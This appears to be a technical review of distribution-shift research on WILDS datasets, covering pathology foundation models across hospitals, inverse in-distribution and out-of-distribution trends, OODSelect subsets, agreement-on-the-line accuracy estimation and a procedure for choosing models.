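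The WiSE-FT figures contradict the earlier gains on iWildCam. With α = 0.5, its OOD score was 4.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so its positive surplus is no reason to prefer it. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also reports that fine-tuned models did better on iWildCam without WiSE-FT, and links this to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance there. That could explain the disagreement, since zero-shot ViT-B/16 has a macro F1 of only 8.7 on the familiar cameras, compared with 15.1 for ViT-L.

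The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also imperfect. Morelli and colleagues took the scores for ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP, CAR-FT, CaRot and StarFT from an earlier paper, but they seem to have run WiSE-FT on WILDS themselves. Their best α for iWildCam was 0.8, yet the resulting model was worse than the earlier paper's fine-tuned model. Their own fine-tuned model was therefore probably weaker than that paper's, and averaging may have improved it slightly.

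The benefits are larger on ImageNet variants. SAE-FT raised average OOD accuracy on them from 59.1% to 64.6%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 82.9%. Zero-shot CLIP is already far above the trend line on these variants, so a method can do well by preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. On the WILDS datasets, CLIP has to learn most of the task during fine-tuning, and limiting how much it changes can lower accuracy. For example, CaRot beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and its variants, but its worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 13 points lower.

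## Do models pretrained on pathology images generalise across hospitals?

Classifiers built on models pretrained on microscope slides usually rank tumour patches above normal ones almost perfectly, even at hospitals that supplied none of the labelled training data. Networks trained from scratch do much worse on Camelyon17-WILDS. Some scatter remains after pathology pretraining. The features still reveal which hospital a patch came from, and accuracy at a new hospital can vary by 16 points depending on the classifier built on them. None of the main studies fitted a line to ID and OOD scores, and most of the scores are so close to the maximum that a line would be hard to detect.

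A pathology foundation model is an encoder (a network that turns an image into features) trained without labels on a very large number of tissue slides. A common training method, DINOv2, matches altered views of the same image, as DINO does. UNI was trained on 100,000 slides, H-Optimus-0 on 500,000 and Virchow2 on 3.1 million, while the Camelyon17-WILDS training set comes from 30 slides.

### Transfer between every pair of hospitals

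Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight frozen models on patches from Camelyon17-WILDS. Koyun trained a linear probe on one hospital and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals, instead of using the official split. Each hospital contributed 20,000 patches, half of them with tumour. Koyun trained the probes on between 140 and 14,000 labelled patches, with three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 2,880 transfer tests.

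The last column of the table averages AUC over all pairs and training-set sizes. The ID scores come from PatchCamelyon, where Koyun used all the training labels.

| Model | Pretraining data | ID AUC, PatchCamelyon | OOD AUC, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 500,000 slides | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| GigaPath | 171,000 slides | 0.980 | 0.992 |
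| Midnight | 92,000 slides | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| CONCH | Pathology images with captions | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| PLIP | Pathology images with captions, from Twitter | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| CLIP | Web images with captions | 0.917 | 0.849 |

CLIP, the only model without pathology pretraining, performs clearly worst. PLIP is the same size and also learned from captions, but its OOD AUC is 0.117 higher. This fits the earlier suggestion that CLIP's web data contain too few relevant pictures to help much with tumour patches.

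For comparison, the ResNet-18s that Aguilar and colleagues trained from scratch had an average AUC of 0.754 at the official test hospital. Koyun's test is somewhat easier because 6 of the 20 pairs involve no change of scanner. Three of the five hospitals used the same scanner, as Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues note in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Those three are the training hospitals in the official split, and each of the two held-out hospitals used a scanner of its own.

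The choice of hospital made little difference to AUC. With all the training labels, average AUC had a standard deviation of 0.008 across the five target hospitals and the same across the five source hospitals. The choice of model mattered more if CLIP is included. The standard deviation of the table's last column is about 0.05 with CLIP and 0.01 without it. The target hospital affected calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) about twice as much as the source hospital did.

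Koyun also measured ID performance on Camelyon17 but treats those scores as upper bounds, because patches from the same slides appear in both the training and the test set. Koyun tried assigning whole slides to one set or the other, but the share of tumour patches then ranged from 0.1% to 83% across the resulting sets, because each hospital has only about ten slides and most of its tumour patches are on two or three of them.

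### Do the ID and OOD rankings agree?

Koyun doesn't list each model's ID score on Camelyon17, but Koyun's tables have enough data to calculate two rough comparisons that the paper doesn't report.

The first uses the PatchCamelyon scores above. Their rank correlation with the OOD scores is 0.90 across all eight models and 0.75 without CLIP and PLIP. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of scores may come from image preparation. Koyun prepared the images differently for the two datasets, and on PatchCamelyon didn't apply the recommended colour scaling for three models, including Midnight.

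The second comparison uses Koyun's reliability index, which multiplies AUC, calibration and stability under transfer. On Camelyon17, the index has a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with ID AUC and 0.93 with OOD AUC. Of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models, it therefore orders 24 the same way as ID AUC and 27 the same way as OOD AUC. This means that ID and OOD AUC must order 23 to 25 of the pairs the same way.

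Models that do better in-distribution thus tend to do better out-of-distribution here. But agreement in rank doesn't show that the relationship is linear, and much of that agreement comes from CLIP and PLIP.

### Features that reveal the hospital

High transfer scores don't mean that the encoders ignore differences between hospitals. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how far such differences shape a model's features. Its robustness index takes each patch and looks at its nearest neighbours in feature space, leaving out patches from the same slide. It counts two kinds of neighbour:

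- *S*, patches with the same tissue class from a different hospital;
- *H*, patches with a different tissue class from the same hospital.

The index is *S* / (*S* + *H*), where *S* and *H* are each summed over all patches. If *S* is 300 and *H* is 100, the index is 0.75. An index near 0 means that patches resemble others from their own hospital more than they resemble the same tissue from other hospitals.

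Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness of the index. Most near neighbours share both the hospital and the tissue class, so they count for nothing. On the Camelyon data, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to a model's score, and different models were scored on different patches. Their alternative compares distances for every patch:

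(*h* − *t*) / (*h* + *t*).

Here *t* is the mean distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and *h* is the mean distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue class from the same hospital. A positive margin means that tissue class affects these distances more than hospital does.

Among 20 pathology encoders, the median margin ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. CONCH and Hibou-L both distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy using nearest neighbours, so encoders with similar accuracy can again have very different features. A DINOv2 model trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20, although it was the worst at recognising tumour. Pathology pretraining seems to make an encoder's features capture more about tissue and, in many cases, more about stains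 and scanners too.

The margin matters most when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data. If one hospital sends mostly tumour slides, a classifier can use that hospital's stain as a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data with increasingly strong links between the two. Encoders with higher margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 at hospitals represented in training and 0.64 at unseen ones.

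Koyun's probes had no such shortcut, since each was trained on a single hospital with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. This may be why the margin is a poor predictor of the transfer scores in *PRISM*. UNI has a slightly negative margin but the second-best OOD AUC, while CONCH ties for the best margin but ranks sixth on OOD AUC.

### Fine-tuning for robustness

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The method needs no labels, but the paper gives few other details. The models' average PathoROB index across three datasets rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows the index on the Camelyon data for seven of the models.

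| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.01 | 0.24 |

For Phikon-v2, the team also clustered the patches by their features and compared the clusters with the hospital and tissue labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Before fine-tuning, the index was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tissue class. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner grouped together, while patches from each of the other two formed a separate group. After fine-tuning, the index was 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tissue class. The fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals, so fine-tuning had made the features less sensitive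 to hospital differences that were absent from that data.

This did not make the features less useful. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. However, Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the PathoROB index doesn't directly measure performance under a shift, and they didn't report how well classifiers trained on the new features perform at held-out Camelyon17 hospitals. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) used less compute by training a small add-on to the encoder with strong image alterations, and also found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

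### A high AUC can hide a large drop in accuracy

An unfamiliar stain may lower all of a model's scores, as it may have done to the ResNet-18 of Siddique and colleagues. This can leave the model's AUC unchanged. Suppose a linear probe gives a patch with features *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b* and predicts tumour when the score is positive. If a new scanner adds the same vector δ to the features of every patch, every score changes by *w*·δ. The ranking of the patches, and so the AUC, stays the same, but many patches may cross the cut-off.

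For example, if the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for tumour and −2 for normal tissue, accuracy is 97.7% and AUC is 0.998. If a new scanner lowers every score by 2, the probe misses half the tumours and accuracy falls to 75%, but AUC stays at 0.998.

Real shifts may be partly a constant offset in a model's features. Filiot and colleagues compared images of the same tissue from seven scanners and found that H-Optimus-0's features appeared to shift by a nearly constant amount. They doubt that correcting this offset would remove the whole difference.

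In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on the same frozen features from Phikon and tested them on the test hospital in the official WILDS split. Two were Gaussian processes, which classify a patch by its similarity to training examples. These two differed mainly in how they approximated the uncertainty of their predictions.

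| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 81.1% | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| Gaussian process, variational | 84.8% | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Gaussian process, sampled | 97.3% | 0.992 | 3.1% |

The two Gaussian processes have almost the same AUC but differ by 12.5 points in accuracy. Half the patches contain tumour, so the figures imply that nearly all of the first two classifiers' errors were missed tumours. We would expect this if the change of hospital had lowered most of the classifiers' scores. The classifiers aren't linear, so the constant-offset calculation applies only loosely.

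Phikon is also one of the least robust encoders by the PathoROB index, at 0.01 on Camelyon. Its features can evidently support 97% accuracy at a new hospital with a suitable classifier. But two studies that train different classifiers on the same encoder could report very different OOD accuracy, and a graph of many such classifiers might show as much scatter as Miller and colleagues found.

### A zero-shot pathology model

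In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model pretrained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, zero-shot. Its AUC was about 0.25 lower at the validation hospital than on patches from the three training hospitals, but 0.03 to 0.06 higher at the test hospital.

The size of the shift didn't predict the loss of accuracy. By one measure of distance in feature space, the test hospital was about twice as far from the training hospitals as the validation hospital was. PathGen-CLIP wasn't trained on images from any of these hospitals, so the validation hospital's images must be harder for it, whether because of the stain, the scanner or the tissue. Guan and Zhou got similar results in 20 batches of 5,000 patches, but the batches came from the same few slides, so they aren't independent.

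The small vision transformer of Siddique and colleagues did better at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, while PathGen-CLIP did the opposite. Which hospital is harder therefore depends on the model, so a study that reports results only from the official test hospital could miss a serious failure.

### Did the models see the test hospitals during pretraining?

Pretraining on unlabelled slides from the test hospital can make a model familiar with that hospital's stain and scanner, even though it can't learn from them which patches contain tumour. The model could then appear effectively robust without being able to handle a hospital whose slides were not in its pretraining data.

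Of the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues studied, only GPFM's developers report pretraining on Camelyon slides, although some developers disclose only part of their data. Guan and Zhou state that PathGen-CLIP was not trained on Camelyon17. GPFM's PathoROB index on Camelyon is only 0.03, so pretraining on Camelyon slides evidently isn't enough to make the features robust.

Overlap between pretraining and test data may matter more on other datasets. Midnight-12k was pretrained only on TCGA, a public archive of cancer slides. It had the best median margin on a TCGA benchmark but ranked seventh on Camelyon. Grisi and colleagues found signs that overlap contributed to the TCGA result. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Midnight-12k also came first on a separate set of oesophageal slides, and Phikon did poorly on the TCGA benchmark despite being pretrained on TCGA.

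### Is there room for a line near the ceiling?

Six of Koyun's eight models have an OOD AUC between 0.984 and 0.995. A line through all eight would depend heavily on CLIP and PLIP, and a line through the other six would depend on differences of a few thousandths. The probit scale doesn't solve this, because an error of 0.003 moves a point ten times as far at an AUC of 0.99 as at 0.85. With about ten slides per hospital, errors of that size are likely.

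General-purpose pretrained models have the same problem. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), they all exceeded 90% OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, which made them hard to tell apart. The ImageNet-pretrained networks that Miller and colleagues tested, by contrast, showed wide scatter. Newer networks or better training settings might explain the difference.

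A useful test would need weaker models as well as strong ones. Koyun has released detailed results for every model, hospital pair and training-set size, and the probes trained on 140 patches may provide some lower scores. The fit should use accuracy as well as AUC, since changing the cut-off affects only accuracy. The test would also need new ID scores from patients outside the training set, because slides shared between training and test data could distort them, as near-copies did in the first version of iWildCam-WILDS.

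## When is it safe to choose a model by its in-distribution score?

Choosing the model with the best in-distribution (ID) score is reasonably safe when models' ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores fall close to a line, as on FMoW-WILDS. It is unreliable on Camelyon17-WILDS, where it can select the worse of two versions of the same classifier. Even when the scores follow a line across a whole test set, higher ID scores can go with lower OOD scores in a large part of it. Developers can often check for a line without labelling any new data by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. On Camelyon17-WILDS, however, ranking models by this agreement tends to put the worse ones first.

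### Where a line holds

Labels for new data are often expensive, and before a model is deployed there may be no new data at all. An ID test set usually exists already. If models' ID and OOD scores fall close to a trend line, a developer can work on improving the ID score and expect the OOD score to improve too.

The risk depends on how tight the line is. If two models' scores come from a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation R on the probit scale, the chance that the model with the higher ID score also has the higher OOD score is

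1/2 + arcsin(R)/π.

The table applies this to the R² values that Miller and colleagues found.

| Dataset and models | R² | R | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.984 | 0.99 | 96% |
| iWildCam, pretrained | 0.881 | 0.94 | 89% |
| iWildCam, from scratch | 0.536 | 0.73 | 76% |
| Camelyon17, from scratch | 0.40 | 0.63 | 72% |

A coin toss would give 50%. These figures are for two models picked at random. Real choices are usually harder because developers choose among their best models, whose ID scores are close together. Even on FMoW, where the line is conjectured to be precise to about one percentage point, a difference in ID accuracy smaller than that is little reason to prefer either model.

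### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how common such lines are. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 models from nine architectures with ImageNet weights, varying the learning rate, training time, image augmentation and amount of training data. In some runs they trained only the last layer. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, including FMoW-WILDS and Camelyon17-WILDS. Each pair had one dataset for training and ID testing and another with the same classes for OOD testing.

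They found four typical patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Effect of choosing by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Trained on clip art, tested on sketches | Picks a good OOD model |
| Vertical line: similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs | Close to a random choice |
| Horizontal line near zero OOD accuracy | Trained on infographics, tested on quick drawings | Makes no difference, since every model fails |
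| No clear trend | Trained at one camera-trap location, tested at another | Close to a random choice |

The study never found a trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. It therefore concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy, because this helps when the two rise together and does no systematic harm in the other cases.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether other measures, including calibration, adversarial robustness and accuracy on artificially corrupted images, predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. None of these predicted it as well, and they added little once ID accuracy was known. Some also correlated with OOD accuracy differently across datasets. Calibration, for example, had a strong positive correlation on one camera-trap dataset and a strong negative one on FMoW-WILDS. The only better predictor was accuracy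 on other OOD datasets for the same task, which requires labels from at least one new source.

### Inverse lines among more varied models

Teney and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a selection of models to find cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises. For their main experiment, on Camelyon17-WILDS, they took ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from random weights. They used ten new seeds per network and trained for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

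They then trained a second, deliberately varied collection. Each run trains 24 linear classifiers together on the same frozen features and minimises

classification loss + λ · Σ ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*h*), summed over training images and pairs of classifiers.

Here *h* is an image's features, and the gradient ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) shows which features most affect classifier *i*'s output. The dot product of two gradients is large when both classifiers depend on the same features, so the second term pushes them to use different ones. Training with this term produced 24,000 more classifiers, with a much wider range of ID accuracy.

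Among the ordinary classifiers built on one network, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy but lower accuracy at the new hospital. The varied classifiers showed this pattern more clearly. For several networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, so the classifier with the best ID accuracy was not the best one OOD. The pattern was harder to see for other networks.

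The inverse relation disappears when the networks are pooled. Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, and got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. The networks perform so differently at the new hospital that the smaller trend within each one is invisible.

The inverse line is good evidence that a better ID score can come at the expense of OOD accuracy. But for someone choosing among ordinary classifiers on this dataset, the bigger problem is that the ID score can't identify the networks with high OOD accuracy. The close-up graphs of the ordinary classifiers, which use the validation hospital, span only about two points on each axis. At the test hospital, classifiers with similar ID accuracy can be around 20 points apart in OOD accuracy if they are built on different networks.

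The team found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including CivilComments-WILDS. When they fine-tuned a small language model to recognise toxic comments, average ID accuracy and accuracy on the worst-off group usually peaked after different amounts of training. When they instead trained a linear classifier on the frozen language model, nearly the same version was best on both measures. An inverse relation is unsurprising on another of the four, a set of bird pictures, because its makers reversed the backgrounds between training and test. The relation was mostly positive on the fifth dataset, which contains hospital readmission records.

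### How selection hides the best models

Developers often use the ID score before the final comparison. They stop training when it peaks, tune the settings to maximise it, and drop the models that score lower. On a dataset where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, each of these steps removes models that would have done better out of distribution.

Suppose one of the hypothetical tumour classifiers learns shape first, then gradually adds colour until it weights both equally. Its ID accuracy rises from 91% to 97%, while its accuracy at a hospital where colour carries no information falls from 91% to 83%. A developer who saves only the version with the best ID accuracy keeps the last one and never learns that an earlier version was more accurate at that hospital.

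Selecting models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy can also mislead researchers who study how it relates to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If they keep only models with nearly the highest possible ID scores, their graph covers only a narrow range of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark whose paper reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy when all the methods tested scored 98% to 99% ID.

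This doesn't mean developers should prefer models with lower ID scores. Most such models are worse, and the ID score can't show where OOD accuracy peaks. Finding the peak requires some information about the new data. Without any, the advice of Wenzel and colleagues is still a sensible default, although it isn't reliable on datasets like Camelyon17-WILDS.

### Subsets on which the relation reverses

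OOD accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set but fall in part of it. Suppose model B has a higher ID score than model A. A scores 80% on every part of the OOD data, while B scores 70% on a quarter of the images and 92% on the rest. B's overall OOD accuracy is 86.5%, so choosing by ID score picks the better model on average, but the worse one for a clinic whose patients mostly resemble that quarter.

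Salaudeen and colleagues, in the paper on how aggregation hides such failures, introduced a method called OODSelect to search for these subsets. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the ID data and record which OOD images each one gets right.
2. Fix the number of images to choose, *S*.
3. Find the *S* images for which the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on those images is as low as possible.

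Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(*S* − sum of weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

The team used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to pick the best version of the selection, and the last 20% to measure the final correlation. They trained 944 models for Camelyon17, so about 190 were not used to choose the images.

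For each dataset, the table shows the largest tested subset with an R of −0.3 or lower. The last two columns give R for two comparison sets of the same size, one of random images and one of the images that models most often got wrong. Terra Incognita is a camera-trap dataset.

| OOD data | Images chosen | R, all images | R, chosen images | Rank correlation, chosen images | R, random images | R, most misclassified |
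|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

CivilComments gives the strongest WILDS result, with a clear reversal on nearly half the comments by both R and rank correlation. The result for hospital 5 is much weaker than its negative R suggests, because its rank correlation is positive. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme scores can't dominate it. The negative R must therefore depend heavily on a few unusual models. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations don't change their conclusions, but for hospital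 5 that is true only of much smaller subsets, such as one of 15,000 patches.

### Why one dataset can look both weakly and strongly correlated

An R of 0.99 or 0.80 on Camelyon17 seems to contradict the R² of 0.40 that Miller and colleagues found. Part of the difference is the choice of statistic, since an R² of 0.40 is an R of about 0.63.

The cutoffs also differ. Salaudeen and colleagues count any R above 0.3 (R² above 0.09) as accuracy on the line, while Baek and colleagues call a relation weak when R² is 0.75 or less (R up to 0.87). Camelyon17, with an R of 0.63, therefore counts as accuracy on the line under the first cutoff but as a weak relation under the second.

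That still leaves a real gap, since an R of 0.99 is an R² of 0.98. The choice of hospitals is probably one reason. Hospitals 4 and 5 have 129,838 and 146,722 patches in the OODSelect study, whereas the official OOD test set has 85,054. Neither can be the official test hospital, so the official split must train on at least one of them. The official test hospital looked the most different, and a milder shift should give a tighter line. The OODSelect collection also mixes pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

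### Would any chosen subset reverse the trend?

One objection to OODSelect is that it searches for images on which better models do worse, so it is bound to find some. Among tens of thousands of images, weaker models will do better on many by chance.

Testing on separate models addresses the simplest version of this objection, that only chance linked the chosen images to the weaker models. If that were so, R would return to about its usual value with new models, but it stayed negative. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a subset that reverses the correlation need not exist, because its images must systematically favour models with lower ID accuracy. On PACS, a dataset of pictures in different styles, the method found one containing only 6% of the images.

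The random subsets show that a smaller test set doesn't reverse the relation by itself. The subsets of the most misclassified examples test whether difficulty does. At the sizes in the table, R stays clearly positive on these subsets for both Camelyon17 hospitals and for CivilComments, so difficulty alone doesn't explain those reversals.

New models are a weaker test when they closely resemble the old ones. A ResNet-50 in the test group may be nearly identical to one of the models used to choose the images, and both may make the same accidental mistakes. The team therefore repeated the experiment with separate architecture families, for example choosing images with ResNets and testing with vision transformers. The strength of the correlation changed, but the reversal remained. Their example is the chest X-rays, where the effect is strongest, so it is less certain that the reversal would also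 hold for the Camelyon17 subsets.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such images. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for most of a subset as large as these, but they could help to reverse the relation.

A subset's practical importance also depends on what its images have in common. In the chest X-rays, 68% of the chosen images had a certain group of pleural conditions, compared with 61% of all images, a real but modest difference. Camelyon17 has too little information about its slides to show what the chosen patches share, so a developer can't tell whether a new hospital would send many patches like them.

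For zero-shot vision-language models, which match images with text as CLIP does, ID and OOD accuracy stayed positively correlated on the chosen images. The weakest correlation was 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models may have seen both the ID and OOD images during pretraining, and if they didn't, neither set is ID for them in the usual sense. Models can also have a correlation of 1.00 without good accuracy, and zero-shot CLIP is often close to chance on Camelyon17 patches.

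### Checking for a line without labels

Checking whether a line exists normally requires labelled OOD data, and someone who has enough of it can simply test the models on it. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for labels by measuring the agreement between two models, which is the share of images on which both predict the same class.

"Agreement-on-the-Line" computed the agreement of many pairs of neural networks on ID and OOD images, and plotted the pairs on probit axes. On datasets where accuracy follows a tight line, agreement also followed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The paper calls this pattern agreement on the line. Where accuracy was not on a line, agreement wasn't either.

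It gives a simple method for estimating OOD accuracy, called ALine-S:

1. Fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* to the pairs' ID and OOD agreement.
2. Check that the pairs lie close to it.
3. Measure a model's ID accuracy on labelled ID data.
4. Estimate its OOD accuracy as Φ(*a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*).

On FMoW-WILDS, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, close to the accuracy line's 0.952 and −0.163. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 54.8%, and the accuracy line gives 53.1%.

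A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others on the OOD data. For models *h* and *h*′ it assumes that

average of Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + *a* · [average of Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)],

where both averages are over the two models. Everything on the right is measurable without OOD labels. One pair gives only an average, but three models give three pairs and so three equations for three unknowns. If the averages for the pairs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the individual values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of 73%, 66% and 58%. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the best compromise.

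Nobody has fully explained why the agreement line matches the accuracy line. A linear trend in accuracy doesn't guarantee the match, which seems to be specific to neural networks. When Baek and colleagues tested random forests and other older methods, the models followed the accuracy line, but their agreement line had a different slope or intercept. Saved versions of a model from a single training run can be enough to fit the line, so the method needs little compute. On a remake of CIFAR-10, accuracy estimates from one run were off by 2.2 points on average.

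Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, extended the idea to fine-tuned foundation models. Models that start from the same pretrained weights can be too alike for their agreement to be informative, so the team varied the random starting weights of the last layer and mixed models with different pretraining. For question answering, language models with different pretraining fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement followed nearly the same line. Vision models with different pretraining, however, can follow different accuracy lines, as pretrained and from-scratch models do on iWildCam-WILDS. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 2% of the true accuracy on the CIFAR-10 remake and about 15% on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, even after the team had removed ImageNet corruptions with a weak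 agreement line.

### Results on WILDS

The table's first three columns of figures come from Baek and colleagues and give the error of ALine-D in percentage points. The last two come from ODP-Bench, in which Yu and colleagues used a different set of models to compare ten ways of predicting OOD performance on 29 datasets. These two columns give the rank correlation between predicted and actual OOD performance for the agreement method and for confidence optimal transport (COT), which compares the classes a model predicts on the new data with the true class frequencies in the ID validation data.

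| Dataset | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error | Rank correlation, agreement | Rank correlation, COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | – | – | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| CivilComments | – | – | – | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Amazon | – | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | −0.64 | 0.80 |

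On FMoW, agreement both confirms the line and gives accurate estimates. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, agreement has a low R², which correctly indicates that the estimates are unreliable. This is useful because most other methods give a prediction without indicating whether it is reliable.

Anyone who ignored the warning on Camelyon17 would tend to choose a bad model, because the agreement method ranks the models nearly backwards there. This is likely because networks can also agree when they make the same mistakes. If an unfamiliar stain makes two networks label every patch as normal, they agree on 100% of the patches but are right on only 50%. A better network that still finds many tumours would agree with them less often.

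COT does well on Camelyon17, probably because it assumes that class frequencies stay the same, and half the patches at every hospital contain tumour. A network that finds tumour in only a third of the patches must be missing some, and COT can detect that. The same assumption would make its results misleading wherever the true class frequencies change. None of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7 on all six datasets, and on iWildCam none reached 0.7.

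A high R² can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues show a case in which a few models with very low accuracy produced an R² of 0.91 between predicted and actual performance, although the rank correlation was only 0.48. *Data Curation Matters* describes a related problem in models that predict people's income from text versions of census data. Some of the models gave the same answer for everyone. Their accuracy on each test set is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so they all land on the same point of the graph. A line from that point to the working models can have a high R² even if ID accuracy doesn't help identify the best working model. The models that give one answer also agree with each other completely, so they could distort an agreement line as well.

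### Testing a suspected shortcut

Developers sometimes know in advance which correlation in their training data might change. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study text classifiers trained on data from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In their training data, the positive label is about four times as common in one source as in the other. They build test sets in which this ratio ranges from 10:1 to 1:10.

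Across five training runs per dataset, accuracy on the worst-off group under the original ratio did not reliably predict accuracy under a reversed ratio. The ratio itself was a good predictor, with R² values of 0.86 to 0.97 on the three main datasets. The team found the same general pattern on its own version of CivilComments, which used race in place of the source. This is weaker evidence against ID selection than the much larger collections of models provide, because five runs of one method cover a narrow range of ID scores, which makes any correlation hard to see.

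Developers can make these test sets from labelled data they already have, so the sets are useful in any case. They show how fast each candidate loses accuracy as the suspected link weakens or reverses, and when selection can't solve the problem. In these experiments, accuracy under the reversed ratio stayed well below ID accuracy throughout training, so even a developer with the right labels would have had no good version to choose.

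### A procedure for choosing a model

These results suggest the following steps:

1. **Fix the ID test first.** Use patients, days or recording sessions that are absent from the training set, because near-copies can hide real differences between models. Remove any model that gives almost every example the same answer.
2. **Keep varied candidates.** Save versions from several points in training and from several seeds, including some with slightly lower ID scores.
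3. **Label some new data if possible.** Suppose two models differ in whether they are right on 10% of images. With 500 independent labelled images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a gap of three or four points is probably real. The images should come from many patients or cameras, since 500 patches from one slide hold far less information.
4. **Without labels, check agreement.** Plot ID against OOD agreement for pairs of neural networks. If the points lie close to a rising line, with an R² of about 0.95 or more, choose by ID score and treat differences of less than a point as ties.
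5. **Compare the predicted classes.** If a model finds far fewer tumours or animals at the new site than expected, and nothing suggests that they are rarer there, it is probably missing some.
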